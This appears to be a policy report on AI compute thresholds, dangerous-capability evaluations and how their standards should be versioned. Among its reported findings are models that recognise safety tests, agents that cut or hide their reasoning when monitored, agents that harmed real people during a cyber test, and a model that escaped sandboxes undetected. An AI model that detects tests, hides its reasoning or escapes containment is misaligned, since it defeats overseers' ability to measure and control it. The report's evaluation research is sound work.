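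The FCC used the same speed threshold in 2024 and 2026 but reached opposite conclusions about whether the country was doing well enough on broadband. In 2024 it concluded that the country was falling short, because about 7 percent of Americans lacked 100/20 Mbps service by land-based networks. In August 2026 it concluded that the country was doing well enough (FCC, 2026). Access had improved to 96.9 percent, but the question had also changed. In 2024 the FCC asked whether everyone had access, while in a 2025 draft notice it proposed to ask whether networks were making progress.

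The Commission also abolished a long-term goal of 1,000 Mbps download and 500 Mbps upload, which it had set only two years earlier. It wrote in its order, as quoted on Slashdot, that it was "impossible to predict long-term technological developments". Anna Gomez, the only Democrat on the Commission, objected, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Pleased With Pace of Broadband Deployments*.

### Availability and need

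The government raised the export limit mainly because fast computers had become common. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) gives the reason as "continuing technological advancement in the computer industry". That reason does not imply that a 28,000-MTOPS computer had become less useful for designing weapons. American engineers reportedly designed the F-22 fighter with a computer rated at 958 MTOPS, and such a computer would have been just as useful for that work after faster ones became common.

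If a foreign army can buy the same computer elsewhere, refusing a licence mostly hurts the American seller, so availability can be a good reason to raise an export limit. But the danger remains and has to be dealt with in another way. GAO therefore recommended that the Defense Department work out what countermeasures the United States needed against military improvements that came from computers, including computers that needed no licence. The department said this was unnecessary because it already assessed foreign military capabilities continuously.

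The FCC raised its minimum speed for broadband because a connection that was adequate in 2015 no longer supported what people did at home. This reason relates directly to the rule's purpose. The market still has some influence, since people watch high-resolution video partly because companies sell connections that can carry it, but the FCC could at least explain what a household could not do at the old speed.

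Raising the export limit frees products from control, while raising the broadband standard means that more homes count as badly served. This may help explain why the export limit changed seven times in ten years and the broadband standard three times in 25. Manufacturers lose sales when the export limit is too low, so they have a strong reason to press for a change. AI developers are in a similar position, because a low threshold brings them extra duties.

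### Training-compute thresholds in AI law

Recent AI laws use training compute, a measure much like MTOPS except that it counts the total arithmetic operations used to train a model instead of measuring a machine's speed. For many language models, it is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model and *D* is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training data. Training a model with 400 billion adjustable values on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

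That model would be above the European Union's threshold but below California's. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

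| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
| In effect | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers from August 2026 | Since January 2026 |
| Who can change the number | The European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The state legislature |
| Duty to revise or review | The Commission must amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art | The Department of Technology must recommend any changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027 |

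The EU's procedure is faster because the Commission can change the threshold without reopening the Act, as it does with the edition of the web accessibility standard. However, the Commission must act "when necessary" rather than by a set date, which leaves almost as much room for argument as NIST's promise to review whether DES was still adequate. California has a firmer timetable, with its first recommendations due within weeks, but the department can only advise the legislature.

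A developer whose model exceeds the European threshold can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users. SB 53, by contrast, defines frontier models by training compute alone.

### How a fixed threshold ages in both directions

Suppose ten companies each train one model a year. The largest model takes 3 × 10^25 operations, the next takes half as much, and so on down to the tenth. A threshold of 10^25 operations covers the two largest. If every company uses four times as much compute each year, the threshold covers four models after one year, six after two, eight after three and all ten after four. The regulator then has five times as many models to supervise, including some from small companies far behind the leader. The MTOPS limit would have come to cover office computers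 in the same way if the government had not kept raising it.

Meanwhile, researchers find ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If the compute required falls to a third each year, matching a leading model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train would take 10^25 operations one year later and about 3.3 × 10^24 after two years. A company could then train a model as capable as the one that first worried legislators and stay well below the threshold.

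| Years later | Models above 10^25 | Compute needed to match the first leader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 10 | 3 × 10^25 |
| 1 | 4 of 10 | 1 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 6 of 10 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 8 of 10 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 4 | 10 of 10 | 3.7 × 10^23 |

The growth rates are invented, but the conflict does not depend on their exact size. Raising the threshold leaves fewer models to supervise but lets more capable models go unsupervised. Lowering it does the reverse. The EU Act directs the Commission to consider both better algorithms and more efficient hardware, but these can call for opposite changes. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while cheaper hardware brings more models above it and creates pressure to raise it.

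Developers can also improve a model in ways that training compute measures poorly. They can give it more time to work on each problem or run many copies together, much as engineers linked small computers into clusters. A small model can also learn from a larger one's answers, and the compute used for the larger model may not be counted in the smaller one's total.

A compute threshold is still useful as a first filter, because a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. Tests of the finished model could then determine which safeguards it needs, though those tests need capability thresholds of their own. The compute threshold should be fairly low, because testing a harmless model wastes some money, while missing a dangerous one could be disastrous.

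### Making an increase depend on the danger

The 1997 export law rightly required an assessment of what people could do with computers whose performance fell between the old limit and the new one. But the President could raise the limit without a proper assessment, and did so repeatedly. A similar requirement for AI would work better if the increase could not take effect until an agency had published the assessment.

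For example, if the Commission wanted to raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations, it could first test a sample of models trained with amounts between the two. If none of them gave an unskilled person substantial help with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack, raising the threshold would lose little protection. If some did, the Commission would have reason to strengthen other defences, such as the screening of DNA orders, before giving up the checks, because many companies would have similar models. This procedure would cover only models above the old threshold. To cover models below it, a regulator needs the power to designate them individually, which the Commission has but California's Department of Technology does not.

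## Dangerous-capability evaluations: how fast they age and what standards exist

A compute threshold can determine which models a developer must test, but the tests must then distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones. Many tests lose this ability within a year or two. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), reports that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months."

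A test is saturated when models score so high that it can no longer tell them apart or rule out a capability. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, gives a rough idea of how fast this happens. The best score rose from about 5 percent in July 2025 to 97.6 percent in September 2026.

### Cyber tests

Cybench, a set of challenges from hacking competitions, came out in August 2024. According to AI World, the hardest tasks had taken teams of human experts nearly 25 hours, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 17 percent. Anthropic later reported single-attempt scores of 89 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 100 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. It released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, 18 months after Cybench came out, and called the test saturated in the model's system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model.

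The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has harder tests. It uses one of them, a set of separate tasks, to estimate the length of task a model can complete 80 percent of the time. Late in 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, according to The National CIO Review's *AI Just Surpassed Every Cybersecurity Benchmark Experts Were Tracking*. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends. They saturated the task set, as The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports, so AISI's estimates for them were very uncertain.

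AISI also has two simulated company networks for models to attack. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both. It completed one of them, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki of Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Cooling Tower was not saturated, since a 30 percent success rate leaves plenty of room for better models. But after the first success, it could no longer be used as evidence that models could not attack such a network.

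Formal standards take a long time to develop by comparison. ISO allows 36 months for a project. In that time, the length of tasks that models can complete would grow about 23-fold if it doubled every eight months, and about 200-fold if it doubled every 4.7 months. A committee that chose its test tasks at the start could hardly guess how difficult they would need to be by the end.

High scores also do not prove that a model could carry out a real attack. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends adding active defenders, because the usual tests contain only passive targets. David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that current tests cover "the most bare bones fundamentals of capabilities". An evaluator therefore can't tell from a saturated test whether the model is safe or dangerous. Irregular, a testing company that works with OpenAI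 and Anthropic, released a new set of tasks in June 2026, including breaking into a restricted network.

### Biological and chemical tests

In May 2025 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain weapons such as pandemic pathogens and use them. Its *System card* (2025) covers an uplift trial, virology questions, attempts to evade the screening of DNA orders, and probing by experts. These tests did not establish that the model was dangerous, but Anthropic explained that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" (quoted by Ho and Berg in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*). ASL-3 is Anthropic's name for that level of danger. Anthropic released the model with stricter safeguards as a precaution.

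Eleven months later, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had probably crossed its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, according to *Section 2* of an online summary of the model's system card. Anthropic had adopted a new policy in February 2026 that puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. It still considered the risk of catastrophe low, but had to rely partly on judgement because the model had saturated many of the tests.

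A harder question remained, which was whether a model could replace the rare expertise that a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind of weapon. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1, released later in 2026, could not. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, agrees that this is probably right but criticises how much the conclusion depended on a few people. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the most important exercises, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The newest automated test dated from May.

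Recruiting more experts would help, though perhaps not for long. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), an account by the research organisation FAR.AI of a July meeting, mentions benchmarks on which models have already surpassed the expert graders.

Developers can also argue by comparing a new model with earlier ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 begins its summary of the catastrophic-risk tests by noting that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which was already on general release. This argument is sensible for a mid-range model but does not work for the most capable one, which is the model people most need to know about.

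### Leaked questions and better elicitation

Saturation is easy to notice because the scores are close to the maximum. A score that looks normal can also be misleadingly high or low.

If test questions leak into a model's training data, the model may score above its real ability and set off a false alarm. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) warns that such leaks become more likely over time. Cyber tests are especially prone to this because many use real software flaws that have since been described publicly. A flaw published in 2025 is a fair test for a model whose training data end in 2024, but the training data of a model trained in 2026 may include the solution.

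SCONE-Bench consists of 405 cryptocurrency programs that attackers had exploited. Mythos Preview reportedly exploited every vulnerability tested. To learn how much of this result came from skill rather than memory, evaluators would have to look separately at attacks that happened after its training data ended.

Better elicitation has the opposite effect, because it can show that an old score was too low even though the model has not changed. Slater said that Armadin's agents, with extra training and human expertise, beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Armadin sells security testing, so Slater has a reason to call public benchmarks "useless", but a patient attacker could also use the method.

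The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 suspected weak elicitation in one of Anthropic's tests, which involved designing RNA sequences. People had two to three hours for the task. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens, which cost about $50. The reviewers estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources, and asked Anthropic to show how the model's score changed with a larger budget. If the score was still rising when the budget ran out, it would be a poor guide to what a well-funded team could achieve.

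### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test can also score below its real ability because it holds back. Even if it doesn't hold back, it might behave more cautiously than in ordinary use. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer models can often tell when someone is testing them.

UK AISI published evidence in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* on 2 December 2026. In 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it.

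The 96 percent figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 was sure it was in a test, or that it hid any ability. Its importance also depends on how often the model wonders about evaluations in ordinary use. If it did so in 90 percent of real tasks, the thought would hardly help it tell tests from real use, but if it did so in 2 percent, the thought would be a strong sign of a test. A model that wanted to behave differently in tests could then do so reliably.

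There is better evidence that some models react to observation. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when it told them a monitor was watching. AISI found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when instructed to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

Evaluators rely mostly on a model's written reasoning to tell whether it suspects it is being tested, and models now need less written reasoning than they used to. Without visible working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models AISI had tested was about six minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some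 faster than they expected. A future model might recognise a test without leaving any written sign.

One remedy is to make tests more realistic, since inconsistent data or tool responses can help a model detect that it is being tested. OpenAI also monitors its models during training and internal use, where they may have less evidence of being tested. But realistic environments take more work to build, and they have to change whenever real companies change their software.

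### Standards and drafts in December 2026

Governments and researchers have produced several documents on how to run such tests, but most are voluntary guidance and many are still drafts.

| Document | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Automated benchmarks | First draft January 2026, comments closed 31 March |
| NIST AI 200-2 | Custom assessments of AI systems | First draft August 2026, comments closed 6 October |
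| NIST SP 2400-801 | Uplift studies | First draft November 2026, comments open until 22 February 2027 |
| International network's guidance | Good practice in evaluation | First document completed July 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Duties of developers of general-purpose models | Published July 2025 |
| STREAM | Reporting of chemical and biological tests | First version August 2025 |
| US pre-release framework | Cyber capabilities and early government access | Finished in August 2026 according to the White House, but not published |

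AI 800-2 is about benchmarks that a computer can run and score by itself. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the three parts of AI 800-2, on choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Evaluators could in principle follow this advice with whichever benchmark is current. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective, but considers them particularly useful when time, expertise or money is short.

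According to NIST's summary, a companion document, AI 800-3, argues that evaluators should explicitly adopt a statistical model when they analyse results. This matters when evaluators repeat a task. An evaluator who runs thirty attempts at one hacking task learns a lot about that task but much less about hacking in general, so an analysis that treats the attempts as thirty separate tasks will overstate the certainty of its results.

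NIST's AI 200-2, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), is broader. It gives organisations a four-stage method for designing assessments for their own purposes, whether the system is a chatbot or a statistical model in a factory. This flexibility should help the framework survive changes in technology, but it also means that two organisations could follow it correctly and produce results that nobody can compare, much as two OSI products could follow the same standard and fail to connect.

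SP 2400-801, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is the closest of the three to dangerous capabilities. NIST opened a 90-day comment period on it on 24 November. "SI" stands for super intelligence, NIST's current label for its AI work. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would grow by more than half before comments closed. This is less of a problem for advice on study methods than for a fixed list of tasks, because an uplift study needs a fair comparison group whichever model it uses.

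NIST's announcements of AI 800-2 and AI 200-2 set closing dates for comments but no date for a final text or a later review. NIST (2026) is taking comments until 18 December on another draft, about attacks against AI systems. Its number, SP 2400-102e2026, includes the year, which at least makes it obvious when a contract cites an old edition.

AISI and its counterparts abroad work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, it now has members from nine countries and the European Union, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network completed its first guidance document in July 2026. Members can compare methods and agree on good practice, but the network is not a standards body like ISO, and its guidance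 is not binding by itself.

#### Europe

The EU AI Act requires that its compulsory evaluations use "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This works like an undated reference, since the requirement should rise as methods improve. The payment-card council's undated reference for TLS pointed to advice NIST had already published, but Paskov and colleagues found in 2024 that no standards existed for these AI evaluations. They proposed that a permanent group of independent researchers write and update standards, arguing that rigid ones could do harm in such a young field.

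The EU's Code of Practice partly fills the gap. Developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act until there are harmonised standards, which are European standards that give those who follow them a legal presumption of compliance. The code calls for state-of-the-art evaluations and precautions against weak elicitation, but does not set a list of tests. European standards bodies missed their original 2025 deadline for the Act's first harmonised standards, which cover high-risk uses such as recruitment rather than the dangerous capabilities of general-purpose models.

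ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known ISO/IEC standard on AI, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work, so a company can be certified without any particular test of what its models can do. STREAM, a narrower and more practical standard written by researchers outside the formal standards bodies, lists what a developer should disclose about chemical and biological benchmarks so that outsiders can judge their rigour. A reporting standard of this kind can outlast the benchmarks it covers, but a saturated benchmark remains uninformative however well its results are reported.

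#### The unpublished American framework

An executive order of 2 June 2026 gave US agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the final determination, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Developers may then give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before release. *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* notes that the order does not require developers to get a licence.

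The process may be less voluntary than it sounds, because recent government action gives developers a good reason to take part. That same month, the government effectively took two Anthropic models off the market by applying export controls, then worked with the company on security before the models returned, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

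The White House showed a draft of its AI evaluation framework to selected companies on 4 August but did not plan to publish it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued to obtain the framework on 1 September, according to its article *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). Semafor reports that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right have also asked for it to be published. Two weeks after the lawsuit, the government had released 132 pages with nearly everything of interest blacked out, according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). Outsiders cannot check from those pages which tests the government uses or how it will replace them when models outgrow them.

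#### State laws that need a standard

Several American states are writing laws that rely on someone knowing how to judge these evaluations. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes the main ones. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits of catastrophic risk. California will approve independent verification organisations but won't require developers to use them. A bill in Congress would require an assessment every six months.

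Kalkar and colleagues note that many of these measures rely on existing guidance, with an acknowledgment that standards are missing. NIST's voluntary drafts could therefore become binding when other organizations' documents require them, as its password guideline did. An Illinois auditor in 2028 will need something to check against, and a 2026 draft may be the most convenient text available.

### How AI evaluations differ from the earlier cases

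Plugs and sockets work together only if their makers agree on a shape, whereas AI developers' products can work without agreed tests for dangerous capabilities. But developers do share some interests. Axios reports that Anthropic is working with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others to create a common benchmark for the harm caused by jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Paskov and colleagues point to software, including AISI's Inspect, that makes it easier for one organisation to run another's tests. Such shared tools could spread without a mandate, but a test that might delay a company's own product probably won't.

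Another difference is that an AI agent may notice the test and react to it, and it can also do things the tester did not intend. A DES chip gave the same output whether a bank or a codebreaker was using it, and a web page has the same contrast ratio whether or not anyone is inspecting it.

UK AISI gave agents internet access during a cyber evaluation, because a real attacker would have it, and in a few runs the agents took sustained action against real people. AISI reported the incident in August 2026 and paused its highest-risk cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume, with tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring. If a law had required an AISI test before every release, developers would have had to wait or release without the test. The new limits may also hide some of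 what an agent can do, because it has fewer tools than a real attacker would.

Containment is getting harder too. AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, isolated environments that restrict what they can reach. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 percent of the runs in which it tried. The figure for earlier models was below 15 percent. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16 percent of all runs. In October, NIST and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation (gHale, 2026, *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*).

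Publication also has drawbacks that it did not have in the earlier cases. Each of RSA's public challenge numbers stayed a fair test until somebody factored it, but a published AI test can end up in training data. A criminal might also learn from a detailed biological test which steps are difficult and how to get past them.

These are good reasons to keep tasks secret, but weaker reasons to hide the rules for choosing tasks, setting thresholds and retiring old tests, as the US government has done. An outside body could also check the secret parts. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 proposed giving a third party all the non-public data behind Anthropic's decision and letting it publish its conclusions, as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio had done for an earlier Anthropic risk report.

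A missed danger may also be impossible to undo, whereas the government could withdraw GOSIP and server operators could switch off export-grade encryption. Once a developer has published a dangerous model's weights (the numbers needed to run it), nobody can recall the copies.

A standard should specify what a developer must do when a test stops giving a clear answer. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards without waiting for proof that the model was dangerous. If it had required proof, the same test results would have allowed a release with weaker safeguards.

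## Versioning: a stable core with dated test annexes

A set of hacking tasks can become too easy within months, while a developer's duty to test its models and to take precautions when the results are unclear could stay the same for years. If a standard puts both in one document, its committee has to reopen the whole text whenever the tasks go out of date. The committee could instead put the lasting duties in a core document and the details that change quickly in annexes, each with its own edition number. The intervals in this table are only illustrative.

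| Part | Contents | New edition |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Purpose, developers' duties, what they must report, who approves annexes | Every five years |
| Task annexes | Test tasks, with separate annexes for cyber, biological and chemical risks | Every six to 12 months |
| Elicitation annex | Minimum tools, time, attempts and fine-tuning | Every six months |
| Threshold annex | The score at which each duty begins, for a named edition of the tasks | With each new task annex |

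Every published result would have to cite the editions used to produce it, for example "34 percent; cyber tasks 2027-1, elicitation 2027-2, thresholds 2027-1". If the same developer's next model scores 50 percent, a reader can check whether the tasks and the elicitation were the same before concluding that the model is more capable. Editing the tasks continuously, as WHATWG does with HTML, would be faster still, but readers would struggle to tell which tasks an old score came from.

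If the annexes are separate documents, a law can use a dated reference for the core and undated ones for the annexes. Legislators would then keep control of the duties without voting on every new set of tasks. But new annexes cannot repair a bad core, just as new versions of GOSIP could not correct the decision to buy OSI.

### Who should write each part

Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts about who should standardise advanced AI. Some wrote standards in formal bodies, some worked for competing institutions such as business consortia, and others used standards in government or industry. The researchers wanted this mix because people who write standards have an interest in their own organisation writing more of them. Their case study was fairness in language models, so the findings apply only indirectly to dangerous capabilities.

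The interviewees thought well of the formal bodies' procedures and reputation. But they said few companies had adopted international AI standards, partly because consortia and government institutes publish so many documents on the same subjects. They also warned that a certificate for a language model might lose its value soon after it was issued.

Roberts and Ziosi conclude that formal bodies should handle "trailing-edge" issues, which are already well established, and leave "leading-edge" technical detail to AI institutes and consortia. For example, a formal standard could set out the process for evaluating a model, and evaluators could use a benchmark from the consortium MLCommons within that process. This division closely matches the one between a stable core and dated test annexes. It requires the organisations to work together. MLCommons has a formal liaison with the ISO/IEC committee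 on AI, but the AI institutes' links with formal bodies appeared weak.

Thresholds fit this division less well, although they have to change often. Many interviewees doubted that technical committees could settle what counts as fair, and deciding how much help to an attacker is too much is equally a question of values. An institute can measure whether a model raises a novice's chance of success from 5 to 10 percent, but a government should decide whether that increase is acceptable.

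### Faster committees and capture

Formal bodies could also try to work fast enough to write the annexes themselves. ISO and IEC have procedures that let an outside organisation submit a specification it has already written. Roberts and Ziosi object that these procedures are still slow compared with AI development, and that lighter scrutiny makes it easier for companies to capture the process.

In October 2025 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC tried a different shortcut for the delayed standards that support the EU AI Act. They asked for a small group of experts already working on the standards to finish six of the most delayed drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) gives the target as the last quarter of 2026. MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) reports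 that several of the key people involved opposed this departure from the usual consensus.

A small group of people who are already active avoids the difficulties that inexperienced newcomers can cause. Slides published by the Council of the EU list as one difficulty that many of the experts joining the work had never drafted standards. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees likewise complained that newcomers reopened questions on which a committee had nearly agreed. But such a group will tend to favour organisations that can pay someone to attend for years. One interviewee said that large technology companies pay experts to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil-society experts struggle to find five hours.

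CEN is also shortening its ordinary procedure. CEN's *Improving the EN Development Process* explains that after a successful enquiry vote, a committee has six weeks to ask for another formal vote or choose a different next step. If it does not respond, CEN publishes the standard. This saves time on undisputed texts, but a committee that is already late has a reason not to ask for the extra vote.

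Consortia are faster than any of these because they consult fewer people. Abdu and Jacobs point out that the companies selling AI also design many of its evaluations, and that people can choose among evaluations strategically because there is so little agreement on which are appropriate. They want standards to come before evaluations, and the public to be represented in making both. A core that specifies who approves each annex would partly meet these aims.

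Capture could be hard to see in capability testing, because a developer's expert may know that the company's unreleased model is good at a certain kind of attack and argue for leaving that attack out or raising its threshold. Excluding developers altogether would lose much of the best knowledge, and some already hardly take part. Interviewees said OpenAI was largely absent from the formal committees. A reasonable compromise would be to let developers propose and criticise tasks in public, but leave votes on thresholds to people who do not work for them.

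### Comparing scores from different editions

When a committee changes the tasks, scores change even if the models do not. This happened to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, in January 2026. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model has an even chance of completing, measured by how long a human expert takes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes how the second edition of its test grew from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which left 102 unchanged.

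| Model | Edition 1.0 | Edition 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

If a law had set a threshold of three hours, GPT-5 would have been below it in one edition and above it in the next. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. Its estimates are also very uncertain, and the new estimates generally fall within the old margins of error.

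METR changed its testing software at the same time, so it ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software to separate the two effects. The software accounted for only a small share of the change, although two models did significantly better with the old version. A standard with separate editions for tasks and elicitation would need the same kind of check whenever both changed at once.

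METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models from the first edition, partly because some were no longer publicly available. The core of a standard could require developers to keep a few earlier models available to evaluators for comparisons between editions.

#### A worked example

Statisticians can link two editions through models that have taken both. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used this idea to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Their formula is

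score = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* controls how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. Not every model has to take every benchmark, as long as enough models overlap.

The numbers in this example are invented. Each edition has 100 tasks, *a* is 1, and the old edition's difficulty is set at 0.

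| Model | Old edition | New edition | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 12% | 0 |
| B | 73% | 27% | 1 |
| C | 88% | 50% | 2 |

*C* − *D* is the natural logarithm of the ratio of tasks solved to tasks failed. For model B, this is ln(73/27), or about 1, on the old edition and ln(27/73), or about −1, on the new one. The new edition is therefore harder by 2 units, and the scores of models A and C give the same difference.

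Suppose the old threshold was 80 percent, which corresponds to a capability of ln(80/20), or 1.39. A model of that capability scores 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^0.61), or 35 percent, on the new edition, so the new threshold should be 35 percent. If the committee kept 80 percent, model C would go from above the threshold to well below it, and the committee would have greatly weakened the rule, perhaps without meaning to. Each threshold should therefore apply only to a named edition of the tasks.

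Now suppose the committee waits another year and tries to link the same two editions through three later models.

| Model | Old edition | New edition | New equivalent of the 80% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 98% | 90% | 42% |
| Y | 99% | 90% | 27% |
| Z | 100% | 90% | None |

The three models do equally well on the new edition and differ by only a task or two on the old one, which could easily be luck. Yet the threshold is 42 percent with one as the linking model and 27 percent with another, and model Z gives no threshold because the formula would require an infinite capability. Ho and colleagues describe the same problem at the other end of the scale, where nearly all models fail a new benchmark and its estimated difficulty is unreliable and probably too high.

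So the committee has to issue the new edition while models still fail a fair number of the old tasks. The core could define the trigger in advance, but the choice of threshold matters. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) measures saturation by the share of leading models that score close to a benchmark's maximum. In its data, one benchmark was saturated if "close" meant within 2 percentage points, three if it meant 5, and six if it meant 10. A much earlier trigger, such as the best model reaching 60 percent, would be safer for linking editions.

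The time available may be short. METR's second edition was "nearly saturated" by the following month, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). By May METR was warning that the test could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also states in its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Committees cannot yet rely on AI to write new tests. METR asked models to design evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

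#### When one number is not enough

The formula assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is not strictly true. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than their formula predicted, while on a benchmark involving images several Claude models did worse and Google's Gemini models did better. If a new cyber edition added active defenders, models A, B and C might imply gaps of 1, 2 and 3 units instead of agreeing on 2. That disagreement would be a sign that the new tasks measured something different, and the committee would have to set a new threshold from the threat model instead of converting the old one.

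Measuring tasks by human working time does not fully avoid the problem, even though an hour is the same length in every edition. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Human times for long tasks are also uncertain, because METR had measured them for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its second edition and estimated the rest.

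A committee that has left the link too late might still learn from how models solve the old tasks. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) had AI judges compare pairs of records, using only tasks that the models had solved. The resulting predictions of performance on harder tasks had 5.3 times less error than predictions from saturated scores alone. However, judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, which worked in a new way. Hiding the models' reasoning also raised the error three- to fourfold in coding, cybersecurity and science, and companies do not always provide that reasoning. A committee could use the method to choose which models to examine more closely, but should not base a threshold on it alone.

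### Secret tasks and outside checks

Evaluators need to keep many tasks secret, which limits what outsiders can verify. METR keeps some of its tasks private but publishes its raw results and analysis code, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Outside statisticians can use these to recalculate the scores, check the link between editions and see whether a few unusual tasks largely determine the result. Such checks are useful because evaluators make mistakes. In March 2026, for example, METR corrected a statistical error that had affected its measurements.

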